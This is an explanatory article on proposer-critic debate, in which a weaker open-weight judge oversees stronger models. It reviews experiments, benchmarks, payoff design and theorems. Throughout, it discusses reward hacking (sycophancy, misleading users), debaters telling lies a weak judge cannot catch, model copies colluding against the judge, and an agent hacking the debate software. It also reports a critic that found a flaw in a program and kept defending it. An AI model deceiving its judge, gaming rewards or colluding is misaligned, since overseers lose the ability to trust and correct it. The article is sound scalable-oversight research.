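# Proposer-critic debate with weaker open-weight judges: structure, incentives and results

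## Why let a weaker model judge a debate between stronger ones

In proposer-critic debate, one strong AI model, the proposer, answers a question, and a second strong model, the critic, examines the answer. A weaker model, the judge, reads the exchange and decides whether the answer is correct. Researchers study this way of checking answers because they expect AI systems to take on work that human supervisors cannot check unaided. In 2026 several groups published experiments on it, many with open-weight judges, which are models whose parameters anyone can download and run.

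### Rewards that the supervisor cannot check

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then adjust it by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer receives a score called the reward, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. For code or arithmetic, a program can compute the reward by running tests or comparing the result with a known solution. No such program exists for a research plan or a summary of a very long document, so developers rely on ratings by people (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) or by another model (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF).

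Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that human labels are expensive. Developers also usually collect them in advance, so the labels increasingly describe the output of an older version of the model being trained. Labels from a model cost less, but they are often poor and an adversary can exploit them. Training itself acts as such an adversary, because if a rater tends to favour long and confident answers, training rewards those qualities and the model drifts towards them whether or not the answers are right.

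Researchers call this reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) list sycophancy, bragging and misleading the user among the behaviours that raters tend to reward by mistake. Reward hacking is hard to notice during training because the reward keeps rising while accuracy falls. A developer with known answers to check against could keep the version of the model from when accuracy peaked, but without them has only the reward to go by.

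*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024) defines the aim of the field of scalable oversight as enabling a less capable evaluator to oversee a more capable model. Debate is one of several proposals for doing this.

### The 2018 proposal

The idea comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, OpenAI, 2018), which starts from how much a human supervisor can do. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. A person cannot perform others, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. In still harder tasks, even a finished, explained answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to find. For these, the paper proposes having a second AI system point out the flaw and letting the first reply, since the criticism may itself be wrong.

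In their version, two agents play a zero-sum game. Each gives an answer, then they take turns making short statements, and a human decides which agent said the most true and useful things. OpenAI's announcement compared the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses, and illustrated the game with a question about the best place for a holiday. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. Alice replies that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The agents follow the line of dispute that decides the question until they reach a statement simple enough to judge, so the judge never has to survey every consideration about Alaska and Bali.

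The scheme depends on the claim that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that the claim is empirical, and supported it with theorems about idealised players and an analogy to Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion program's move is good, but can watch two copies of the program play the game out from there and count the score.

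Their one experiment with a machine judge used handwritten digits. Two agents saw the whole image, while the judge, a small image classifier, saw only the six pixels that the agents took turns to reveal. One agent argued for the true digit and the other for a false digit named in advance. The classifier recognised 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. With debate, the honest agent won on 88.9% of the test images, where a win required beating all nine possible false digits. The setup favoured the honest agent in one respect, because neither agent could misreport a pixel, whereas an agent that argues in words can invent evidence.

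Irving and colleagues argued that the judge's ability limits what debate can achieve only up to some threshold, above which the debaters' skill is the limit. They did not know whether people are above that threshold. A person may not follow the argument, or may keep believing a false opening statement because it fits what they already thought.

### A small model in place of a person

A direct test would need AI systems that clearly surpass people at the task, and people willing to judge a very large number of debates. Few such systems existed in 2018, so Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge could not see. The debaters would then have an advantage in knowledge rather than in reasoning ability. The digit game worked this way, as did many later experiments in which the judge could not read the story under discussion.

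Language models now come in many sizes, so researchers can create a difference in ability directly by choosing a judge weaker than the debaters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using language models as stand-ins for human judges. A weaker judge can see everything, including the problem and the proposed answer, and still miss the error. Kenton and colleagues also see the weak judge as a realistic part of future practice, because a company could well use its previous model to supervise the training of its next one.

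The gap in ability between debater and judge varies a good deal. Elasky and colleagues measured how often each model solved the problems alone. Among the open-weight models, the debater Qwen3.5-122B solved 73.7% of programming problems and its judge, Qwen3.5-35B, solved 65.2%, while the debater gpt-oss-120B solved 67.7% and its judge, gpt-oss-20B, solved 59.0%. Among the closed models, the debater Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of grid puzzles and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. The open-weight pairs therefore test supervision across a fairly narrow gap, though the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

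A small language model is an imperfect substitute for a person in other ways. It may make mistakes that a person would not, and it may share blind spots with the debaters, since judge and debaters always came from the same model family in the experiments of Elasky and colleagues. OpenAI's announcement described machine judges as metaphorical representatives of humans, to be replaced eventually by people or by models trained on people's judgements.

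The preference for open-weight judges is mostly practical. A language model chooses each word from a list of probabilities, and anyone who runs the model can read that list. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, asks the judge to reply "yes" or "no" to the question of whether the answer is correct, and computes

P(proposer wins) = P("yes") / (P("yes") + P("no")).

If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 and "no" a probability of 0.20, the proposer's score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. Computing it takes one pass through the model. Researchers who have only the verdicts must ask the judge repeatedly and count its answers. Kenton and colleagues used the closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge and averaged eight verdicts on each debate. This method allows only nine different scores, so many answers tie.

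Fine-grained scores and low cost both matter when an experiment ranks many answers. For each question, Arcadia Alignment generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, which made 50,000 complete debates. Generating the speeches with the closed model Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about $500 per question, while judging them with the open-weight Qwen3.6-35B cost about $3, for half an hour on one H200 graphics processor. Open weights also help others repeat the work, because they can keep the exact judge and run it on the same transcripts years later. A company may change or withdraw a model that it offers only as a service.

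The one-word verdict prevents the judge from reasoning in writing before it rules. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that a judge used in real training would probably write out its reasoning first.

### Better verdicts or better answers

Experiments on debate ask two questions that are easy to confuse. Judge accuracy is how often the judge's verdict on an answer matches the truth. Proposer accuracy is how often the proposer's answer, or the answer that a selection procedure picks, is in fact correct. An invented example shows them coming apart:

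A proposer answers 60 of 100 problems correctly, and a judge working alone correctly labels 70 of the 100 answers as right or wrong. With a critique to read, the judge correctly labels 85, so its accuracy rises by 15 percentage points while the proposer's stays at 60%.

The answers could not improve because nobody changed them. To get better answers, someone has to use the judge's verdicts, either to train the proposer or to pick the highest-scoring answer from several samples.

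A fallible judge can still help select better answers. For example, a judge might be right 65% of the time on correct and incorrect answers alike, and a proposer right 60% of the time. The proposer gives two answers to each problem, and we keep the one the judge accepts, tossing a coin if it accepts both or neither. If the errors are independent, about 67% of the answers we keep are correct. More generally, Arcadia Alignment argues that the judge's signal only has to be informative on average for the proposer to improve.

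Elasky and colleagues study the quality of the judge's labels, while Arcadia Alignment and Kenton and colleagues care mainly about whether the proposer's answers get better. A gain in one measure is weak evidence of a gain in the other. A judge may do well on ordinary answers but fail on the answers that training produces, since training favours answers that the judge overrates.

### The benchmarks

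All these groups use problems whose answers a program can check. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 11,690 programming competition problems, and a solution counts as correct if it passes the tests. Competition sites rarely publish their tests, so Wang and colleagues had one language-model agent write programs that generate test inputs and another write programs that reject inputs that break the problem's rules. They then checked the tests against 1.72 million past submissions already marked as passing or failing. *LiveCodeBench* (2024), another collection of coding problems, also requires solutions to pass hidden tests. Its maintainers keep adding new problems so that models are less likely to have seen them in training.

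ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor ARC-AGI-2 consist of puzzles on coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of input and output grids, infers the rule that turns each input into its output, and applies it to a new input. The answer is correct only if every cell matches. miniF2F is a set of competition-style mathematical statements, written here in the formal language Lean. The proposer writes a proof, and the Lean checker either accepts it as complete or reports an error.

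*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) adds olympiad mathematics from three collections, IMO-AnswerBench, UCMO and OlymMATH-Hard. A solution counts as correct if its final answer matches the reference, which is the loosest of the checks. In one pilot debate, the critic accepted the decisive step of an argument without verifying it, and the final number was still right. The paper therefore leaves mathematics out of its main experiments.

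Faulty tests can invalidate an experiment on debate. Elasky and colleagues found at least one defect in 646 of the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, a popular set of Python tasks. One task specifies a series of dates that includes both endpoints, so 1 to 10 January should give ten entries, but its test passes only code that returns nine. Scoring against that test marks a judge wrong for accepting a correct solution and a critic right for attacking it.

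Debate is meant for uncheckable work, but the experiments test it on problems that a program can check. Without known answers, nobody could tell whether the debaters had informed the judge or fooled it. The answers are used only to grade the experiment. The judge does not see them, and Kenton and colleagues also kept them out of the reward in debate training, because a developer who had such answers would train on them directly and not need a judge. Arcadia Alignment adds that if debate training fails on verifiable tasks, it will almost certainly fail on vaguer ones.

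Success on programming tasks may not carry over to open-ended work such as research plans. A critic of a program can produce an input on which the program fails, and the judge can work through it, but an objection to a research plan rarely comes with such concrete evidence. Elasky and colleagues therefore treat the extension to open-ended work as a hypothesis that their experiments do not test.

The debaters in these studies are also no longer the strongest models. The most capable debaters tested by Elasky and colleagues were Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which solved 62.5% and 60.5% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. By October 2026, Google and Anthropic had both released stronger models. Closed models judged both debaters, so the ARC-AGI-2 results provide no evidence about open-weight judges.

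## How the game is played

Researchers vary what happens between the proposer's answer and the judge's verdict. Arcadia Alignment compared three versions of the game. In the shortest, the judge reads only the answer. In the next, it also reads a critique, and in the longest, it reads the answer, the critique and the proposer's reply.

### Who sees what, and when

The shortest game is answer-only judging. The proposer sees the problem and writes a program, a grid or a proof. The judge then reads the problem and the answer and gives a ruling. On the grid puzzles, the judge also reads the proposer's written reasoning.

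Adding a critic makes the game one move longer. The critic reads the problem and the proposer's answer, then writes one to three paragraphs. The judge reads the problem, the answer and the critique, and the proposer cannot respond.

In the longest game, the proposer reads the critique and writes one to three paragraphs in defence. It cannot change its program or grid, so the judge always rules on the original answer. Each speaker reads everything written before its turn, and the critic does not reply to the defence.

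Elasky and colleagues also start with an answer and then a first statement from the critic, followed by two rounds of rebuttals. In each round, the proposer and the critic write at the same time, and each sees the speeches from earlier rounds but not what the other is writing. The proposer can answer a first-round objection in the second round, but cannot answer an objection that first appears in the second round. In each round, Elasky and colleagues show the judge the critic's speech after the proposer's.

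Some earlier experiments let the judge question the speakers between rounds. Elasky and colleagues tried this with Qwen3.5-122B, found no significant effect on accuracy, and left it out.

### Forced critics and free critics

Arcadia Alignment uses a forced critic. On programming problems, the critic's only job is to argue that the program is wrong, and its instructions forbid it to concede or hedge, however good the program looks. It should trace the program on small inputs and edge cases, such as empty input, ties or a single element, and look for mistakes such as a misread problem or a loop that runs one step too far. It then picks the one to three strongest flaws, quotes the relevant code and, if it can, gives an input on which the program fails. On grid puzzles, the critic should point to specific cells that break the rule. On Lean proofs, it should look for steps that do not achieve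 their purpose or cite lemmas that do not exist in the library.

The proposer replies under instructions that match the critic's. If the critic names a failing input, the proposer should trace its program on that input and show the output. If the critic's trace is wrong, the proposer should point to the line where the trace differs from what the code does. Like the critic, the proposer is not allowed to concede, even when the critique is plainly right.

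In the study by Elasky and colleagues, the critic is free to agree or disagree with the answer. It reasons in writing before declaring its position, and both debaters can read this reasoning for the rest of the debate. Elasky and colleagues told the critic to try the problem independently, list inputs likely to break the program and work through them one by one. In the prompt, they described the exercise as a collaborative code review and told the critic to agree with a reasonable solution even if it would have solved the problem differently. The critic's choice is final because neither debater may change position during the speeches.

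The two studies also differ in what counts as a flaw. Arcadia Alignment's critic may argue that a program is too slow. Elasky and colleagues rule out arguments about speed and memory, and accept any reasonable reading of an ambiguous problem.

A forced critic objects to every answer, so the judge learns nothing from the fact that it objects and has to weigh the particular flaws it raises. A free critic can agree or object, so its stance is itself evidence if it is usually right. The judge can then do well by copying that stance without checking anything, which makes it harder to tell whether the argument helped. But a free critic never has to invent a flaw in a correct answer.

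To save money, Arcadia Alignment switched off the reasoning mode of its debater, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the critic had to start attacking before it had worked out where the error was. It often raised and retracted several supposed flaws before finding a real one. The group notes that these false claims make the judge very suspicious, even when the last objection is sound.

### Written and one-word verdicts

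Elasky and colleagues ask the judge to rule separately, in writing, on whether the answer is correct and whether the critic's stance was right. In their main prompt for programming problems, they tell the judge to do its own trace of the program on at least one example and to treat the proposer's defence as biased. To reject a program, the judge needs a specific input and the wrong output that results. If still in doubt, it should lean towards accepting the program.

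The judge ends with its verdict in JSON, a text format that software can read. Small models sometimes fail to do this. When Elasky and colleagues tried a shorter prompt without the instructions on how to check the program, the share of debate verdicts from the open-weight judge gpt-oss-20B that their software could read fell from over 99% to 87%. The judge's scores also dropped, and part of that drop may be due to unreadable verdicts rather than worse judgement of programs.

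Arcadia Alignment's judge gives only the one word "yes" or "no", and the proposer's score is the share of "yes" in the combined probability of the two words. An invented example follows one program through the three lengths of the game:

| What the judge has read | P("yes") | P("no") | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.63 / 0.90 = 0.70 |
| Answer and critique | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.18 / 0.90 = 0.20 |
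| Answer, critique and rebuttal | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.38 / 0.95 = 0.40 |

The two probabilities add up to less than 1 because the judge gives some probability to other words, such as "Yes" with a capital letter. Dividing by their sum makes the score depend only on how likely "yes" is relative to "no". In the example, the critique lowers the score a lot and the rebuttal partly restores it. Real scores can move even further. On one LiveCodeBench problem, the judge gave the same incorrect program a score of 0.59 after one critique and 0.0 after another.

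Arcadia Alignment also tried letting the open-weight judge Qwen3.6-35B reason in writing before ruling on LiveCodeBench debates. It took eight verdicts on each one, which gives coarser scores than the one-word method.

### One problem from start to finish

Elasky and colleagues published the full record of a debate on a problem called "Construct a tree". A program receives two whole numbers, n and s, and must build a tree with n vertices. Each vertex has a subtree, which consists of the vertex itself and everything below it, and the sizes of all the subtrees must add up to s. If no such tree exists, the program must print "No". (Among the trees that fit, it must also choose one that keeps the largest number of children at any vertex as small as possible.)

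The total is smallest when all the other vertices are children of the root. The root's subtree then has size n and the other n − 1 subtrees have size 1, so the total is n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1. With three vertices, for example, the smallest total is 5.

The proposer, Qwen3.5-122B, wrote a program that prints "No" if s is below n or above n(n + 1)/2. The upper limit is right, but the lower limit should be 2n − 1. If n and s are both 2, the program prints "Yes", although the only tree with two vertices has a total of 3. The program passed four of the ten hidden tests.

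The critic, the same model in another role, traced five inputs before taking its stance. For the input where n and s both equal 2, it assumed that a total of 2 was possible and so counted the program's output of "Yes" as a success. It agreed that the program was correct.

In the first round, the proposer explained its method and traced one of the problem's sample inputs. While preparing its speech, the critic worked out that the smallest total is 2n − 1 and that the program might therefore fail. It then recalled its instruction not to change position and defended the program. The software left this reasoning in the recorded speech. In the second round, the proposer brought up the same input and dismissed it as a hypothetical boundary case, and the critic agreed again.

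The open-weight judge, Qwen3.5-35B, rejected the program. It cited the correct minimum and traced an input that neither debater had tried, n = s = 3, for which the program builds a tree with a total of 5. When the same judge had seen only the problem and the program, it had accepted the program after tracing the sample inputs and one trivial case.

Elasky and colleagues present this as a debate in which the critic supplied the decisive objection. The critic did find the objection, but its declared stance was wrong throughout. If the software had kept the preparatory reasoning private, the judge would have read two speakers defending an incorrect program. The verdict therefore depended partly on a leak as well as on the rules, and the rule against changing position made the correct verdict harder to reach.

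### What the comparison conditions isolate

A judge might do just as well without a debate, so Elasky and colleagues compared the same judge's verdicts after a debate with its verdicts after reading less or different material.

| Condition | What the judge receives | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | The problem alone, which the judge must solve | How hard the problem is for the judge |
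| Answer-only judging | The problem and the proposer's answer | The judge's own ability to check an answer |
| Consultancy | The same, plus two rounds of speeches by the proposer | The effect of one-sided argument |
| Double consultancy | Two answers, each with its author's defence | The effect of a second speaker who is not a critic |
| Debate cut to the critic's first statement | The problem, the answer, and the critic's stance and reasoning | The effect of a single critique |
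| Full debate | The same, plus two rounds of speeches by both debaters | The effect of the rebuttals |

The value of one critique is the score for debate that stops after the critic's first statement, minus the score for answer-only judging. Comparing full debate with this shortened version gives the value of the rebuttals. Comparing full debate with consultancy shows whether the judge does better hearing from both a proposer and a critic than from the proposer alone.

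These comparisons work best when the answers stay the same across conditions, since otherwise one condition might get answers that are easier to judge. Elasky and colleagues reused the proposer's answers wherever the same model and problem appeared in several conditions. The exception is the consultancy run with the closed Gemini models on ARC-AGI-2, where some answers differed from those in the other conditions.

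Answer-only judging is the closest of these conditions to ordinary training with AI feedback, in which a model scores an answer directly. This makes it as important a comparison as consultancy for anyone deciding whether to use debate. One-sided argument can mislead a judge, so debate might beat consultancy and still do no better than showing the judge only the answer, which takes less compute.

In direct answering, the judge has to produce a solution instead of labelling one. A judge that guesses at random will label about half the answers correctly but will almost never write a working program, so the percentages for solving and labelling can't be compared directly.

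Double consultancy addresses the objection that debate helps only because a second speaker adds text and computation. Two consultants solve the problem independently, and each defends its own answer without seeing the other's work. The judge then labels both answers. The match with debate is imperfect because the second consultant produces a new solution, while a critic checks the existing one. Arcadia Alignment addressed the same objection by letting a single proposer think for as many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) as the longest debate contained.

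### The version with two proposers

In earlier experiments, reported in February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako also tested debates between two proposers. Each wrote its own solution, and the two then argued over two rounds of simultaneous speeches. The judge ruled on each solution separately and could accept both or reject both.

Elasky and colleagues later gave up this version because the debaters had no incentive to engage with each other. If the judge rates each debater only on the quality of its own answer, a debater gains nothing by finding an error in the other's answer. A critic has no solution of its own to promote, so it has to address the proposer's.

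The two-proposer debates also went badly when both solutions were wrong. On a cleaned-up version of BigCodeBench, with the closed models GPT-5-mini as debaters and GPT-5-nano as judge, the judge was right in these cases 11% of the time after a debate and 62% after double consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako suggested that a judge who sees two confident speakers answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. In a later paper, however, Elasky and colleagues attribute the judge's high rate of false acceptances to remaining faults in the problems and tests. Some of the solutions counted as wrong may have been right, so the 11% is poor evidence against having two proposers. The lack of incentive to engage is a stronger reason against it, and does not depend on the benchmark.

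### Other games called debate

"Debate" also refers to a method in which several models answer a question, read each other's answers, revise their own and then take a majority vote. It has no weaker judge and is meant to improve the models' answers. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* cites evidence that on reasoning tasks this method does no better than a simple majority vote over the same number of responses.

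That study also used a weaker judge, but mostly in debates with assigned sides. The experimenters gave each debater one of two answers to argue for, one right and one wrong, and the judge chose between them. They also assigned each consultant an answer, which was wrong half the time. They meant this to represent the worst case of training on human feedback, in which people cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues object that it makes consultancy an artificially weak baseline for debate, because the consultant must often defend an answer it would never have given. Their own consultant defends the answer it chose, an arrangement known as open consultancy.

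The 2024 study also introduced "open debate", in which one debater argues for the answer the model would give if asked directly, and the other must argue for the alternative. Arcadia Alignment's game is similar in that the proposer chooses its answer and the critic must oppose it. But open debate has only two possible answers, so refuting one establishes the other, and the opponent has a definite answer to defend. In Arcadia Alignment's game, the critic attacks a program or a proof without offering an alternative, and the judge can reject the proposer's answer without accepting another.

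Elasky and colleagues freed the critic as well. They say Zachary Kenton, the lead author of the 2024 study, had suggested this as the fairest comparison with open consultancy. One commenter, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, replied that this no longer sounded like adversarial debate but like a grader with some scaffolding around it, and that research on oversight needs to test the adversarial game. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their version is not adversarial and said they want to train models under both sets of rules.

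## What each role is rewarded for

If developers train models through debate, each player will gradually learn to do whatever is rewarded. The case for debate therefore depends on whether a proposer is rewarded more for being right than for being hard to criticise.

### The zero-sum payoff

Let J(a, c) be the judge's belief, from 0 to 1, that answer a is correct after reading critique c. The proposer receives J(a, c) and the critic receives −J(a, c). The two rewards add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. The critic looks for the critique that brings J lowest, and a proposer that expects this chooses the answer with the highest minimum:

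max over a of [ min over c of J(a, c) ]

According to Arcadia Alignment, the proposer is rewarded for the answer that survives the strongest critique. Suppose a proposer can submit a correct program or an incorrect one. Seeing only the programs, the judge gives the correct one 0.70 and the incorrect one, which looks tidier, 0.85. The critic's strongest objection to the correct program lowers its score to 0.55. But the critic can name an input on which the incorrect program fails, which lowers its score to 0.10. The proposer therefore gets a higher reward for the incorrect program without a critic, but for the correct program with one.

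This works even if the judge's scores are inaccurate, as long as the lowest score a critic can force on some correct answer is higher than the lowest score it can force on any incorrect one. But if the proposer has no correct answer to give, the payoff rewards the wrong answer that is hardest to attack. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward an agent that admits ignorance and can show that the ignorance is justified. Arcadia Alignment's proposers could not admit ignorance because their instructions required an answer.

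A judge could also just name a winner. Irving and colleagues point out that a losing player then has a reason to gamble, as a Go player who is behind may start a large fight. In a debate, the gamble could be a search for a subtle argument or a lie. A graded score such as J discourages gambles that make the player's average result worse.

### Why correct answers should win, and when they would not

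The argument for this payoff depends on the critic being able to find and explain a flaw in any incorrect answer, and on the judge being able to check it. It also depends on someone being able to show that an objection to a correct answer is false.

Sometimes the critic cannot find an input that exposes a program's flaw. One incorrect program in Arcadia Alignment's experiments used a search method that works only if costs fall steadily and then rise. The critic suspected this and traced two inputs, but by its own account the program handled both correctly, so the critic could only assert that some larger input would fail. In the example above, if such a critique lowers the incorrect program's score only to 0.70, the proposer again earns more by submitting it. Irving and colleagues want the two players to be about equally strong because a much stronger proposer could tell lies that the critic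 cannot refute.

Other errors are hard to state because they are spread across many small judgments. A forecast may go wrong by giving slightly too much weight to each of forty pieces of evidence, and a critic that objects to any one of those weights seems to be quibbling. Irving and colleagues suggest that one player summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They expect this to work when the pieces combine by a simple operation such as addition, but are unsure about other cases.

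A judge that cannot check an objection may reward the critic for a false one. In one of Arcadia Alignment's problems, a walker starts at the centre of a tree and moves to a random neighbour at each step, and the program must compute the average number of moves needed to visit every vertex. The program used a wrong formula. Two critiques tested it on the smallest tree with two arms, three vertices in a row, for which the formula gives 6. One critique also calculated an average of 6 and called the match accidental. The other calculated 4 and declared the program wrong.

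The correct value is 5. The walker reaches one end in a single move. If x is the average number of moves from there to the other end, then x = 2 + x/2, because after two moves the walker is equally likely to have reached the other end or to be back where it started. This gives x = 4 and a total of 5. The program does fail on this input, but both critiques got the arithmetic wrong. The open-weight judge responded to the first critique with a score of 0.59 and to the second with 0.0. Under the zero-sum payoff, the critic gets the full reward for the second critique, because its reward depends on the judge's score and not on whether its calculation is right.

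False objections matter most with a forced critic, which has to attack correct answers too. Suppose it invents a failing input for the correct program and the score drops to 0.05. The proposer now earns more from the incorrect program, at 0.10. A rebuttal r gives the proposer a chance to reply, and the payoff becomes

max over a of [ min over c of ( max over r of J(a, c, r) ) ].

If tracing the invented input raises the correct program's score back to 0.60, while no defence raises the incorrect program's score above 0.15, the proposer is again rewarded more for honesty. But the proposer can use the same turn to defend a wrong answer, so a rebuttal helps only if true defences convince the judge more than false ones. Irving and colleagues propose asking for the judge's opinion after every statement. If the last statement still changes which side the judge favours, the debate is unresolved.

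Even if all four premises hold, training may not find the best moves. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both agents learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, so that an agent that starts lying again wins. OpenAI acknowledged that self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, had worked well in Go and other games, but that no theory guaranteed it would reach optimal play or correct statements in debate.

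### What an objection tells the judge

Bayes' rule shows how much a judge can learn from the critic's stance alone. The odds that an answer is correct after an objection are

(odds before) × P(objection | correct) / P(objection | incorrect).

A forced critic objects with probability 1 whether the answer is correct or wrong, so the fact that it objected doesn't change the judge's odds that the answer is correct. The judge can still learn from the quality of the objection. If a strong critic can offer only vague complaints, the answer is more likely to be correct.

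A free critic's response does change the odds that an answer is correct. Suppose that 60% of answers are correct, and that the critic objects to 10% of the correct answers and 70% of the incorrect ones. The initial odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If the critic objects, they fall to 1.5 × 0.1/0.7 ≈ 0.21, a probability of about 18%. If the critic agrees, they rise to 1.5 × 0.9/0.3 = 4.5, or about 82%.

### Rewards for a critic that may agree

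The forced critic departs from the 2018 proposal, in which both agents choose what to argue for and may argue for the same thing. The game is still zero-sum because the judge picks one winner. A zero-sum reward suits the free critic less well, because if the critic rightly agrees with a correct answer, either the proposer or the critic would have to lose despite being right.

Elasky and colleagues describe an alternative in the comments on their post. The proposer and the critic receive opposite rewards when they disagree. They receive nothing when they agree, unless both are wrong, in which case both receive a penalty. Economists call such a game mixed-sum, because the players' interests conflict in some outcomes and coincide in others. With rewards of 1 and −1 and a judge that is always right, the payoffs are:

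| Answer | Critic | Proposer's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Agrees | 0 | 0 |
| Correct | Objects | +1 | −1 |
| Incorrect | Agrees | −1 | −1 |
| Incorrect | Objects | −1 | +1 |

Elasky and colleagues do not work out when the critic should object, but the table is enough to calculate it. Let p be the critic's estimate of the chance that the answer is correct. Its average reward is

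- for objecting: p × (−1) + (1 − p) × (+1) = 1 − 2p
- for agreeing: p × 0 + (1 − p) × (−1) = p − 1

Objecting pays more when 1 − 2p > p − 1, which simplifies to 3p < 2, or p < 2/3.

A critic that thinks an answer has a 60% chance of being correct should still object, because it expects −0.2 from objecting and −0.4 from agreeing. Without the penalty for agreeing with a wrong answer, the critic should object only when it thinks the chance is below 1/2. Doubling the penalty would raise that threshold to 3/4. A judge therefore has to know the reward scheme to interpret an objection, which may mean only that the critic has moderate doubts.

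The table also gives the proposer an odd incentive. A correct answer earns the proposer 0 if the critic agrees and +1 if the critic wrongly objects, so a proposer that is sure of its answer would gain by making the answer look doubtful, which is the opposite of what a supervisor wants.

The 2/3 threshold holds only if the judge is perfect, and a developer with a perfect judge would not need a critic. With a fallible judge, rewards depend on the verdict, whether or not it is correct. Let r be the chance that the judge rejects the answer after the critic objects, and s the chance that it rejects the answer after the critic agrees. On average, objecting earns the critic 2r − 1 and agreeing earns it −s, so the critic should object when 2r − 1 > −s. The critic's opinion of the answer matters only through its effect on the verdict.

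If the judge copies the critic's stance, r = 1 and s = 0. Objecting always earns 1 and agreeing always earns 0, so training would push the critic to object to everything. It would then behave like a forced critic, and its stance would give the judge no information. Elasky and colleagues suspect that their judges often did little more than copy the critic's stance, so this could become a problem in training.

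Elasky and colleagues proposed these rewards for future work. In the experiments they report, they trained none of the models.

### The "scaffolded grader" objection

In a comment, Julian Michael compared the free-critic version to a grader with scaffolding. He saw why open consultancy might be a more realistic baseline, but thought that without an adversarial setting researchers are "just playing around with scaffolding methods".

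The objection matters because debate is meant to work even when a model is trying to get a wrong answer accepted. Testing a critic prompted to review code collaboratively measures how much a helpful second opinion improves the judge's labels, but not what happens once the critic is rewarded for its effect on the judge.

Elasky and colleagues conceded Michael's point but added that the mixed-sum rewards keep the conflict wherever the two players disagree. This addresses his concern for future training, but their existing results still come from a cooperative critic. Arcadia Alignment's forced critic is closer to what he asked for, although its hostility also comes from a prompt rather than training.

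### Collusion between copies of one model

Arcadia Alignment uses the same model as proposer and critic, as do Elasky and colleagues. Irving and colleagues recommend this as an easy way to match the players in strength. They also suggest letting each agent read the other's internal activations, which would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not always easy to refute.

Two copies of a model might also cooperate against the judge. Irving and colleagues considered but rejected rewarding both agents whenever both are honest. Nobody can define honesty in advance, so in practice the reward would go to statements that sound honest, and the agents could earn it by telling consistent lies.

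In a zero-sum game, the players have no joint gain to share, so a critic that keeps quiet about a flaw loses exactly what the proposer gains. Irving and colleagues add that this remains true if the agents remember earlier debates, because treating each debate separately is still an optimal strategy. They note one exception, in which an agent hacks the software that runs the debate so that both players win every time.

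The mixed-sum rewards also give the proposer and critic little reason to collude, because their combined reward is never positive. It is 0 when they disagree or when the judge accepts an answer they agree on, and −2 when the judge rejects an answer they agree on. If they had agreed to pass off a wrong answer that the judge would accept, the critic would earn 0 by staying silent but 1 by exposing the error and convincing the judge.

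This protection depends on the critic pursuing only its own reward. The pair's combined reward is the same whether the critic exposes the flaw or stays silent, so a critic that pursued the combined reward would have no incentive to expose it. Crediting each role separately in training should discourage models from pursuing the combined reward, but neither study tested this because neither trained its debaters.

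Models can also fail together without colluding if they share blind spots. Elasky and colleagues thought that a critic and a judge from the same family probably share them, and planned to test pairings across families. No reward scheme directly removes this problem, because a critic cannot report an error it does not detect.

### What the theorems promise

Irving and colleagues supported their proposal with results from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require. They replaced the human judge with a program H that answers yes or no and whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. They asked which problems this judge could settle if the players had unlimited computing power and made the best possible moves.

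| What the judge reads | When the proposer wins | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| The question q | H(q) is yes | P |
| An answer x | For some x, H(q, x) is yes | NP |
| An answer and a critique y | For some x and every y, H(q, x, y) is yes | Σ₂P |
| An answer, a critique and a rebuttal z | For some x and every y there is a z that makes H(q, x, y, z) yes | Σ₃P |
| A number of statements that grows with the question | The same pattern continued | PSPACE |

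These conditions are the max-min payoff for a judge that scores only 0 or 1. "For some x" corresponds to the proposer's maximum and "for every y" to the critic's minimum. Complexity theorists believe but have not proved that each class in the table contains problems that the class above it does not. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

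Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle such a problem. There are 25 primes below 100. Suppose Alice claims 26, and Bob disputes it. Alice must say how many lie in each half of the range, and she says 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. The second number should be 10, so Bob points to the upper half, and Alice has to split that too. If she lies about a total, she must also lie about at least one of its halves. After at most seven splits, they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up and test whether that number is prime.

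Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, because no real model has unlimited computing power. Bob, for example, must know the correct count for every range Alice names, which is impractical for very large numbers.

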